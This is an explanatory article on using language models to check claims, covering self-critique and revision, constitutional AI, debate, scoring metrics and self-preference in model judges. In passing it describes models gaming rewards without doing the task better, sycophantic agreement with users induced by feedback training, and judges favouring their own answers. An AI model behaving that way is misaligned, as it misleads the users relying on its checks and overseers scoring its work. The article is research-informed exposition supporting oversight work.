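# Self-critique, constitutional AI and debate: using language models to check claims

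## What checking a claim with a language model involves

Self-critique, constitutional AI and debate are families of methods for checking claims with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The claims usually come from language models too. These models write fluently about nearly anything, but some of what they write is false, and readers often lack the time or knowledge to tell which parts. Researchers therefore have models do some of the checking. In self-critique, a model criticises and revises its own answer. In constitutional AI, developers train a model on judgements of how well its answers fit a set of written principles. In debate, several models argue over an answer, sometimes in front of a judge.

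Whether a language model can find its own errors depends largely on where they come from.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product with one factor per token, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives as

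P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

A language model calculates the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. This process does not compare the answer with the world unless someone has connected the model to a search engine or another outside tool.

The model computes the probabilities using its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining, the longest stage for most models, adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model continues documents but does not yet answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, with the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet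 gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training (post-training), gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

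Kalai and colleagues explain why language models make factual errors by distinguishing patterns from arbitrary facts. Models seldom misspell because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but birthdays follow no such pattern. If the training text mentions a person's birthday once or never, the model learns that the answer should be a date without learning which one. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound for this case: a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound holds even when every sentence in the training text is true. A model can avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then its output no longer matches the text it was meant to learn.

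In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate when checking them. The checking task uses a set of statements, half valid and half random errors, and accepts each one to which the model assigns a probability above a threshold. Two correction terms loosen the bound. One is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with the 364 wrong dates for each birthday, and the other is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

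The birthday case is discouraging for anyone who wants to use a model as a checker. The model gave a false date because it lacked the knowledge, so it also has little to check the date against, and asking it to look again mostly produces another guess. (The disagreement between the three dates is itself a warning sign, which some methods use.) Other errors are easier to correct. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. In this case the information was available, and more work recovered it. How much a model can correct itself probably depends heavily on the mix of these two kinds of error in the task.

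Post-training should teach models to abstain when they would otherwise guess, but the usual tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this incentive.

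Some tests now penalise wrong answers. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. If the net score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, as its description suggests, it answers about 12% of questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest "hallucination rate", 4%, which is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct. The other responses in that group are partial answers or no answer. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate without answering many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, presumably because it declines most of the questions it cannot answer.

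### Prompting and training

A prompt is the text a person gives a model. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so an instruction such as "check each step" has an effect only while it remains in the text. Training does change the weights, so it can affect every later answer, including answers to people who never asked for a check.

Prompting a language model to check a claim produces a criticism of that claim, which someone can read and dispute. Training changes how often the model makes errors on average, but it doesn't produce a finding about the particular claim a user wants to check.

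Much of the training described in later sections is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, something outside it gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward may come from people's preferences, an answer key or another model. Lambert describes the reward in training on human preferences as at best a proxy for what the developers want, and a model can get a higher reward without doing the task any better.

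Training can also make a model a less reliable checker. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, written for life scientists, warns that training on human feedback induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Pasting in a conclusion and asking whether it is sound therefore biases the reply toward agreement.

### The jobs in a check

Any check involves writing an answer, finding a fault in it, deciding whether the fault is real, and repairing it. The model that writes the answer is the *generator*. Whoever looks for faults is the *critic*, and whoever reads the answer and any arguments about it, then decides whether it is right, is the *judge*. The generator usually repairs the answer. Papers also call the generator the proposer, the prover or Alice, among other names. When the generator is called Alice, the critic is called Bob.

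One model can fill all of these roles in turn under different prompts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model as both generator and critic, and a smaller model with fixed weights as the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also uses a weaker model as the judge, for instance Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6. People can fill the roles too, most often that of judge.

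How much a judge can learn from a critic's objection depends on the critic's instructions. The critic of Elasky and colleagues may agree or disagree with the answer. In one of the prompts they tried, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to present the strongest evidence against the answer, whatever the answer is. Because that critic is told to object every time, the judge can learn little from the fact that it objected and has to rely on the content of the objection.

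Deciding whether a fault is real is the easiest step to skip. If a criticism goes straight into a revision, nobody has checked it, and a mistaken objection can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Finding the fault is also hard. In *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, published in Communications of the ACM, Ryo Kamoi, whose team at Penn State surveyed the research on self-correction, calls error detection the bottleneck.

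A judge's verdict can be wrong, so to find out whether a method works, researchers need the *ground truth*, the correct answer as known from outside the method. Many experiments therefore use mathematics problems with an answer key or code that can be tested. But a model's opinion isn't needed on such tasks. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that with an answer key available, one would train on the key directly. Elasky and colleagues treat it as an open hypothesis that their results carry over to questions no program can verify.

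### Three families of methods

In self-critique, a model reads its own answer, lists faults and writes a new version. The simplest form adds no new evidence, and it helps only if it corrects more wrong answers than it creates. Variants hide the original answer from the checker, use outside tools, or train a separate critic that reports its findings to a human reviewer.

Constitutional AI starts from a written set of principles, the constitution. Developers use a model's judgements against those principles to produce training material or rewards. Using the judgements as rewards is called AI feedback training. This checking shapes how the model is trained and happens before anyone asks the finished model a question, so a claim in the model's answer still has to be checked.

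Elasky and colleagues note that "debate" refers to two procedures that share little beyond the name. In consensus debate, several models exchange answers and reasons, then vote or converge. In judged debate, two models argue against each other and a judge, usually weaker than they are, decides. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* recounts that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed judged debate in 2018, when language models were still too weak to try it properly. Judged debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer unopposed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the ordinary situation of someone questioning a chatbot about its answer.

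The methods differ in mechanism, cost, reliance on the model's own judgement, and measured effect. The mechanism is who does which job and what each party sees. A basic self-revision takes about three model calls (answer, critique, new answer), while Kenton and colleagues sample their judge eight times for every answer they score, and human reviewers cost far more than either. A critic that runs the code or opens the cited source relies less on its own judgement than one that only rereads the text, so it can be wrong about less. The measured effect means little without knowing the baseline, since a gain over a single unchecked answer may vanish against a simpler method that uses the same amount of computing.

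### Scoring a check

Suppose a critic checks 100 claims, 20 of which are false. It flags 60% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones.

| | Critic flags it | Critic passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| True claims | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 8 false claims that the critic didn't flag are *misses*, and the 8 true claims that it flagged are *false alarms*. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The 8 false alarms are only 10% of the 80 true claims, but they are 40% of the 20 flags. There are four times as many true claims as false ones, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many mistaken flags.

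Of the 80 claims that passed the check, 8 (10%) are false. The check has cut the error rate among the claims a reader would accept from 20% to 10%. This is useful, but a claim that passes is still far from guaranteed to be true.

Precision also depends on the share of claims that are false. If the same critic checks 1,000 claims from a more careful writer, of which only 50 are false, it catches 30 of them and raises 95 false alarms, so 76% of its flags are mistaken. Precision measured on a test set full of planted errors will therefore overstate the critic's precision on mostly sound text.

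Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides much of this. The critic in the table is right on 84 claims out of 100, but a critic that never flagged anything would be right on 80. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) shows how accuracy misleads in this way whenever one class is much larger than the other. Two other scores correct for this, and both are common in work on debate.

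- *Macro-F1* gives the smaller class as much say as the larger. The F1 score combines precision with the share caught (as their harmonic mean), and macro-F1 averages the F1 for false claims, 0.6 here, with the F1 for true claims, 0.9, to give 0.75. The critic that never flags gets 0.44.
- The *Matthews correlation coefficient* measures how closely the flags track the truth, and is high only when the critic does well on true and false claims alike. It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for coin tossing. Here it is (12 × 72 − 8 × 8) / √(20 × 20 × 80 × 80) = 0.5, and by Chicco and Jurman's convention the critic that never flags gets 0.

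Papers differ on which class they call positive, which confuses readers who compare them. When a critic is looking for errors, a false positive would naturally mean a false alarm. Elasky and colleagues instead use the term when a judge endorses a wrong answer, which is a miss in the table above.

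## Having a model critique and revise its own answer

The simplest way to check an answer is to send it back to the model that wrote it. In self-revision, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction, the model revises its answer without new evidence such as search results, the output of running code, or a hint about whether the first answer was right. Researchers disagree about whether this works. Most of the disagreement is about how many right answers the model spoils while fixing wrong ones.

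### The procedure

Aman Madaan and colleagues gave the method its usual form in *Self-Refine* (2023). They used one model and three prompts, with no extra training. The first prompt asks for an answer, the second asks for feedback on that answer, and the third asks for a new version that uses the feedback. The program repeats the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition. Two examples from *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) are a fixed number of rounds and a sign that the output has stopped improving.

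In two of the examples in *Self-Refine*, a model revises a chatbot's reply about table tennis to make it more engaging and a program to make it faster. A model can detect that a reply is dull by reading it, but it often can't detect a false claim that way.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the same three steps to reasoning problems. In one problem, a host invites 16 friends and buys 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, at $2 a bag, because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the missing quarter twice and answered $18. The second prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and the third began "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer". GPT-3.5 found the error and gave the right answer, $24. On another problem, it correctly calculated that a man spends $75 on yogurt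 in 30 days. The same review prompt, an instruction to find problems whether or not there are any, then led it to report a mistake in that calculation.

Noah Shinn and colleagues proposed a related method in *Reflexion* (2023). After attempting a task, the model writes a short reflection on the result, which stays in the prompt for the next attempt. Success rose by 22 percentage points on AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and by up to 11% on Python programming problems. The result that prompts the reflection comes from outside the model, so this isn't strictly self-revision. Much of the improvement seems to come from that outside signal. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), Tie, Yuan and colleagues ran the method on six tests with and without external tools. Average accuracy rose on all six with tools, but fell by 10 to 19 points on five of them without tools.

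### Choices in the prompts

A model can critique and revise its answer in response to one prompt or two separate ones. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used both designs in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. For logic puzzles and word games, they used one follow-up prompt to have the model check its answer and give a final one. For questions that need long reasoning, they had the model write a separate critique first, because this can identify specific gaps before the model rewrites anything. They didn't compare the two designs on the same task, so it is unclear which is better.

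The results depend heavily on how forcefully the prompt asks for faults. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried three versions of the second prompt on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The table gives averages over three tests.

| Second prompt | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The original question again | 29.3% | 9.1% |
| "I think your answer is likely to be correct", then a request to refine it | 14.6% | 3.8% |
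| "Are you sure? Please reconsider and answer the question again." | 48.7% | 32.2% |

"Are you sure?", which many people type when they doubt a chatbot's answer, led Llama 3 8B to correct the most wrong answers but also to spoil the most right ones. The model initially answered 62% to 71% of questions correctly, depending on the test. Given those starting scores, the rates at which it corrected and spoiled answers imply a net loss of about 2 to 5 percentage points on each of the three tests.

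Each round of critique and revision adds two model calls, and extra rounds seldom help. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on grade-school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Some other models regained part of the loss in the second round, but none ended with higher accuracy than it had before revision.

The last choice is what to do when the critique is inconclusive. The arithmetic prompt in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) begins "Act as a verifier, not a fresh solver" and tells the model to keep the earlier answer unless it can point to a concrete contradiction. This protects right answers, but it can also prevent revision. With OLMo-3-7B, the program kept the first answer on 1,301 of 1,319 problems, 432 of them by default. It got 533 right both before and after the check, which required a second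 call for every problem.

### When revision pays

Two rates describe what a revision does. The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of initially wrong answers that it makes right. The harm rate, *h*, is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. Suppose a model answers *N* questions with initial accuracy *a*. It has (1 − *a*)*N* wrong answers, of which it repairs a share *r*, and *aN* right answers, of which it spoils a share *h*. Dividing by *N* gives

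change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*.

The change is positive when (1 − *a*) × *r* is larger than *a* × *h*, which rearranges to

*a* < *r* / (*r* + *h*).

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. A model that starts above it loses by revising.

Zhang gives the counts for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about short passages.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
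|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 2,762 | 159 | 2,921 |
| Wrong before | 122 | 227 | 349 |

Revision corrected 122 of the model's 349 wrong answers, a recovery rate of 35.0%, and spoiled 159 of its 2,921 right answers, a harm rate of 5.4%. The model ended with 37 fewer right answers, a drop of 1.1 percentage points. At these rates, revision improves accuracy only when the model starts below 35.0 / (35.0 + 5.4), or about 87%, and this model started at 89.3%. To break even from there at the same recovery rate, it would have needed a harm rate of about 4.2%.

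The smaller Llama-3.1-8B had the same recovery rate on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, but a much higher harm rate of 19.1%. Its accuracy still rose 25.5 points, because it started at 17.4% and had few right answers to change to wrong ones.

This condition is equivalent to *r* / *h* > *a* / (1 − *a*), so the required ratio of recovery rate to harm rate rises with initial accuracy. At 50% initial accuracy, the recovery rate only has to exceed the harm rate. At 90%, it has to be more than nine times the harm rate, and at 99%, more than ninety-nine times.

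The formula is exact for the run that produced the rates, but using the break-even point to predict another run assumes the rates stay the same. A better model's recovery rate could be lower because its remaining errors are probably harder to repair.

### Early gains and where they came from

The first papers on self-correction reported large improvements. Huang and colleagues found that some of the methods had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model tried again only if its first answer was wrong. They ran the procedure with and without this help. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

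| | No revision | Stopping when the answer is correct | One round, no help | Two rounds, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

A program that revises only wrong answers has a harm rate of zero, so the formula can't produce a loss. On a multiple-choice test, even replacing those answers with random guesses would raise accuracy. When right answers could be revised too, every gain in the table became a loss. A plausible reason for GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA is that the wrong options are often somewhat relevant to the question, and a prompt to find problems pushes the model towards one of them.

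GPT-4 answered 200 questions per test, so its first-round loss on CommonSenseQA is only five questions. The consistency of the results is more convincing than any single result. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and all three lowered accuracy on both tests.

Some apparent gains also came from a poor first prompt, with revision supplying an instruction that should have been there from the start. In one task from *Self-Refine*, the model has to write text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't make clear that it had to use all of them, but in the feedback step the model had to identify any that were missing. Revision raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues added the word "ALL" to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% without revision, and revising those texts lowered coverage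 to 75.1%.

In 2024 Ryo Kamoi's team at Penn State reviewed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and checked whether each experiment started from the best answer the model could have given with the same information. Many didn't. Some gave the model worked examples with wrong labels for the first answer and correct ones for the revision. Others had a model remove harmful content from its answers without first asking it to avoid such content. The survey found no major study in which prompting a model to give feedback on its own answers improved them on general tasks under fair conditions.

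Kamoi and colleagues did find exceptions. They expect self-revision to work where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a list of politicians born in New York is hard to write without error, but the model can check each name with a separate, simple question. In Game of 24, the player combines four given numbers to make 24, and checking a solution takes one line of arithmetic. Kamoi and colleagues also found good evidence that revision works when reliable outside tools guide it, or when the model has been trained on a large set of corrections.

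### Gains on answers that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues tested that idea in June 2026 on five newer models. Their clearest case is satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of conditions, such as "x1 is true, or x15 is true, or x19 is false", and solving it means finding values for all the variables that meet every condition. This can be very hard, but checking a proposed solution only requires going through the conditions one by one.

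They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), which has 23 kinds of reasoning task, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after one revision. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

| | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6 → 65.0* | 17.0 → 25.7* | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
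| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6* | 28.8 → 31.9* | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7* | 35.3 → 47.0* | 39.0 → 42.8* | 13.5 → 20.0* |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9* | 38.2 → 43.4* | 42.0 → 47.8* | 16.5 → 23.5* |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100* | 80.9 → 82.3* | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview, except on HLE, where it is Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

On SAT, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average and made almost no correct answers wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all of its correct answers. One would hope for this result when the model can actually carry out the check.

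The gains on HLE are of a different kind. Claude Haiku 4.5 started with 22 right answers out of 200. Revision overturned 17 of them, a harm rate of 77%, and corrected 22 wrong answers. The model had a net gain of five only because it had so few right answers to lose. This looks more like guessing again than finding errors, so someone relying on a particular answer would have little reason to prefer the revised version.

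Some of the SAT gain may come from the prompts, because only the second tells the model to go through the conditions one by one. Stav and colleagues made sure the second prompt added no information about the task, but a fairer test would also put the checking instruction in the first. They also didn't compare revision with using the same amount of computing to generate several independent answers. A short program can check a SAT answer perfectly, so the result matters mainly for tasks where answers are similarly easy to check, but not by a program.

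To see whether ease of checking explains the gains more generally, they had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score each BBEH task from 1 to 100 on how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it takes. Across the 23 tasks, the average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of verification and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning required. Revision added 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who owns what, but lost 4.3 points on film recommendation, which scored low on both scales.

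These correlations are suggestive, but the scores are subjective ratings by models and there are only 23 tasks. Zebra puzzles had the largest gain but scored only 36 for verifiability. The pattern is weaker for individual models. The correlation with verifiability is significant for three of the five, and the correlation with reasoning intensity is significant for two.

### Losses in 20 of 28 models on BoolQ

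In September 2026 Zhang published a broader test of 29 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on three benchmarks, covering 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from given correlations.

The BoolQ losses are the most informative part, because nearly all the models start at 80% to 90% there and have little room to gain. The GSM8K gains need more caution, because Zhang reports a starting score of 17.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Tie and colleagues measured 81.6% for the same model with an ordinary prompt. Something in Zhang's set-up, perhaps a tight limit on answer length, must have lowered the scores of the first answers. So part of the 25.5-point gain comes from correcting for the set-up,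 which is the unfair comparison that Kamoi and colleagues warned about.

The largest gain on Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56.1% to 83.7%, may have a similarly simple explanation, which is that the model began answering "no" more often. Three models score exactly 84.77% before revision, which is probably the score for answering "no" to every question.

Zhang also varied the wording of the prompt for 11 models on BoolQ, keeping the first answers fixed. One instruction was neutral, two urged the model to keep its answer, one mildly and one strongly, and two urged it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Stronger pressure to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

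### Revising only some answers

If revision helps on some questions and hurts on others, a program can try to pick the questions where it helps. Zhang trained small statistical classifiers to determine whether to keep the first answer or have the model revise it, before any revision exists. Their inputs include how much probability the model gave to the words it wrote, how close the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were, and whether the answer had the required form.

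| | Keep first answer | Always revise | Revise selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

In the first row, which is the best case, revising every answer lowered the score by 8.5 points, but revising selectively raised it by 5.2, so the model's uncertainty did help identify answers worth rechecking. In the second row, nearly all the improvement comes from revision and hardly any from selection. In the third, the classifier blocked every useful change.

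Zhang also had a selector choose among the three policies for each model and task. In 10 of the 82 cases, its choice did worse than leaving the first answers alone. Zhang calls the selection results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every classifier was tested on questions it hadn't been trained on. The method also needs a set of questions with known answers for each new task, which many users won't have. Users who have such a set can measure *r* and *h* directly, and may find that always revising or never revising is good enough.

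### Why the results are compatible

Initial accuracy explains part of the conflict. Yang and colleagues measured both rates for 11 models. On GSM8K, their figures give a break-even accuracy of about 84% for Llama 3 8B and about 88% for GPT-4 Turbo, so GPT-4 Turbo was the better reviser by this measure. But Llama started below its break-even accuracy, at 71.0%, and gained 7.1 points, while GPT-4 Turbo started above its own, at 93.6%, and lost 1.5. Two papers that each tested only one of these models would have disagreed about whether revision helps.

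The rest comes from the rates themselves, which depend on the task and the prompt. On SAT, the reviser can check an answer against the conditions, so it has little reason to abandon a right one. On a question of fact that the model doesn't know, rereading the answer doesn't help it tell whether the answer is right, just as DeepSeek-V3 had nothing to check its invented birthdays against. Models also tend to miss their own errors even when they have the information to find them.

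Huang and colleagues mostly tested models that were already doing well, on problems whose answers can't be checked quickly, with prompts to find faults. Stav and colleagues chose tasks where revision had a good chance of helping, and many of their models started with low scores. The earlier paper's title is too sweeping as a general rule, but the paper's results on the tasks it tested still hold.

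When a model checks its own claims in ordinary prose, the conditions are probably unfavourable more often than not. Most sentences from a good model are already true, and few factual sentences contain the information needed to verify them. A contradiction between two paragraphs or a sum that doesn't add up is closer to SAT, because the model can check it from the text alone, so a second look is more likely to help.

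### Over-revision

A model can also replace its answers almost regardless of how good they are. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick certain words on the board and avoid others. Stav and colleagues had each model reconsider its clue before giving it. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The same model changed only 2.1% of its guesses in Hangman, so how often it revises depends on the task and prompt.

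The rate of changed answers is useful because anyone can measure it without knowing the right answers. If a model is usually right on 90% of such questions and changes 40% of its answers, at most 10% of its answers were wrong to begin with, so at least 30% were right before it changed them. On questions with a single right answer, each of those changes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

How often a model changes its answers doesn't reliably show whether revision helped. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its Codenames clues and scored better, presumably because many clues are acceptable and its second ones were stronger. Llama-3.1-70B changed under 9% of its BoolQ answers, fewer than it had initially got wrong, and still lost accuracy.

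An extreme fall in accuracy may reflect badly formatted answers rather than poor judgement. Devstral-2-123B dropped from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Zhang counts an answer as wrong if the program can't read it, so the model may have reversed its answers or merely stopped giving them in the required form. Reading a few of the changed answers would help distinguish these explanations.

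### Models that already re-check their reasoning

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 may already check and correct steps in the reasoning they write before answering, so an extra round of revision may repeat that work. Tie and colleagues found that adding correction methods to such models brought only marginal gains and took considerably more time. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model because its training drew on R1. Its accuracy rose slightly on some tests and fell slightly on others. With about 100 questions per test, such small differences could easily be due to chance.

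Gemini Pro's gains in the table above are mostly small, which fits this account. They also fit the simpler explanation that a model with few errors has little to correct. To improve, a model that starts at 97% accuracy needs a recovery rate more than 32 times its harm rate. Gemini Pro met this condition on SAT because it changed no correct answers to wrong ones.

Other results fit this pattern less well. Zhang included five smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. All five lost accuracy on BoolQ, by up to 3 points, but gained 1.6 to 6.5 points on GSM8K. They may have gained because their first pass was cut short and the second gave them more time to finish. Zhang limited another reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and 650 of its 1,319 first attempts on GSM8K hit that limit. But a second pass didn't help that model, as it corrected 27 answers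 and spoiled 31.

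## Making the check independent of the answer

A check is independent of an answer to the extent that an error in the answer doesn't make a matching error in the check more likely. Self-revision has little independence because the same model writes and reviews the answer in the same conversation. Using a new conversation, another model, or evidence from outside any model can make the check more independent. How much each helps depends on why models miss their own errors.

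### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, measured these two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or closing nested brackets. A program marked the first wrong step in the bracket puzzles. People marked it in the others, and although they had no special expertise, they agreed almost perfectly about where the errors were. GPT-4 did best of the five language models tested, naming the right step, or correctly reporting that there was no error, 53% of the time.

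Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location of each error, had it rewrite that step, and let it continue from there. It corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when it rewrote a randomly chosen step. Giving the location helped a lot, but most of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so "can correct them" is a generous description.

Even a perfect locator can cost accuracy. PaLM 2 sometimes reached a right answer through a wrong step, and rewriting that step could spoil the answer. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, the recovery rate was 44% and the harm rate 7%, which by the break-even formula pays only below about 87% initial accuracy. (The harm rate rests on 3 of 45 right answers, so the true break-even point could be quite different.)

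These models are old, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still have trouble locating errors in students' solutions, even when given a correct solution.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) had three models guess where their own errors were and then use the guesses as hints. GPT-3.5 corrected 27% of its errors without hints and 15% with them, and Claude 3 Haiku's rate fell from 29% to 13%. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a wrong hint sends the model to the wrong step. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but in the results table DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30.

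Li also proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models, corrected only 17% of its errors. Li reports that most of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly, while most of GPT-3.5's were calculation mistakes. The idea is plausible and would explain why a better model can correct a smaller share of its errors, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and the uncertainty range for its correction rate (6% to 35%) includes the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own errors, and the percentages reported for DeepSeek's error types can't come from all 30, so Li must have used only some of them.

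### The self-correction blind spot

A model can also leave an error in place even when it knows enough to correct it. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's reply. In one example, the user asked what 1 + 1 is and said the answer is 3, and the model corrected the user at some length. In the other version, the user only asked the question, and Tsui started the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and let the model continue. The model ended the reply without correcting the error.

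Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

On average, 14 open models that don't reason before answering were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer after an error in their own reply than after the same error from a user. At that rate, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error would do so only about 28% of the time when the same error is in its own reply.

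Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used in post-training, which are mostly polished answers. In five common collections, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections for reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot, so the 64.5% figure is probably far too high for most current leading models.

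The figure also comes from planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthdays it invented, and changing the apparent author can't help with that. Tsui's test also differs from an ordinary review because nobody asked the model to check anything, so it had to interrupt its own reply to make a correction.

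### Self-preference

Models that judge answers tend to favour their own, a bias called self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists it among several known biases, including favouring an answer because of its position in the prompt.

Early measurements of self-preference did not distinguish bias from a justified preference for better answers. As *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may be right every time. To separate the two, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with reference scores for the same answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) instead uses questions with known answers. It finds that stronger models prefer their own answers more, but that much of this preference is justified.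 Harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer, persists mainly on questions that the judge answers poorly. Having the judge reason before giving a verdict reduces it.

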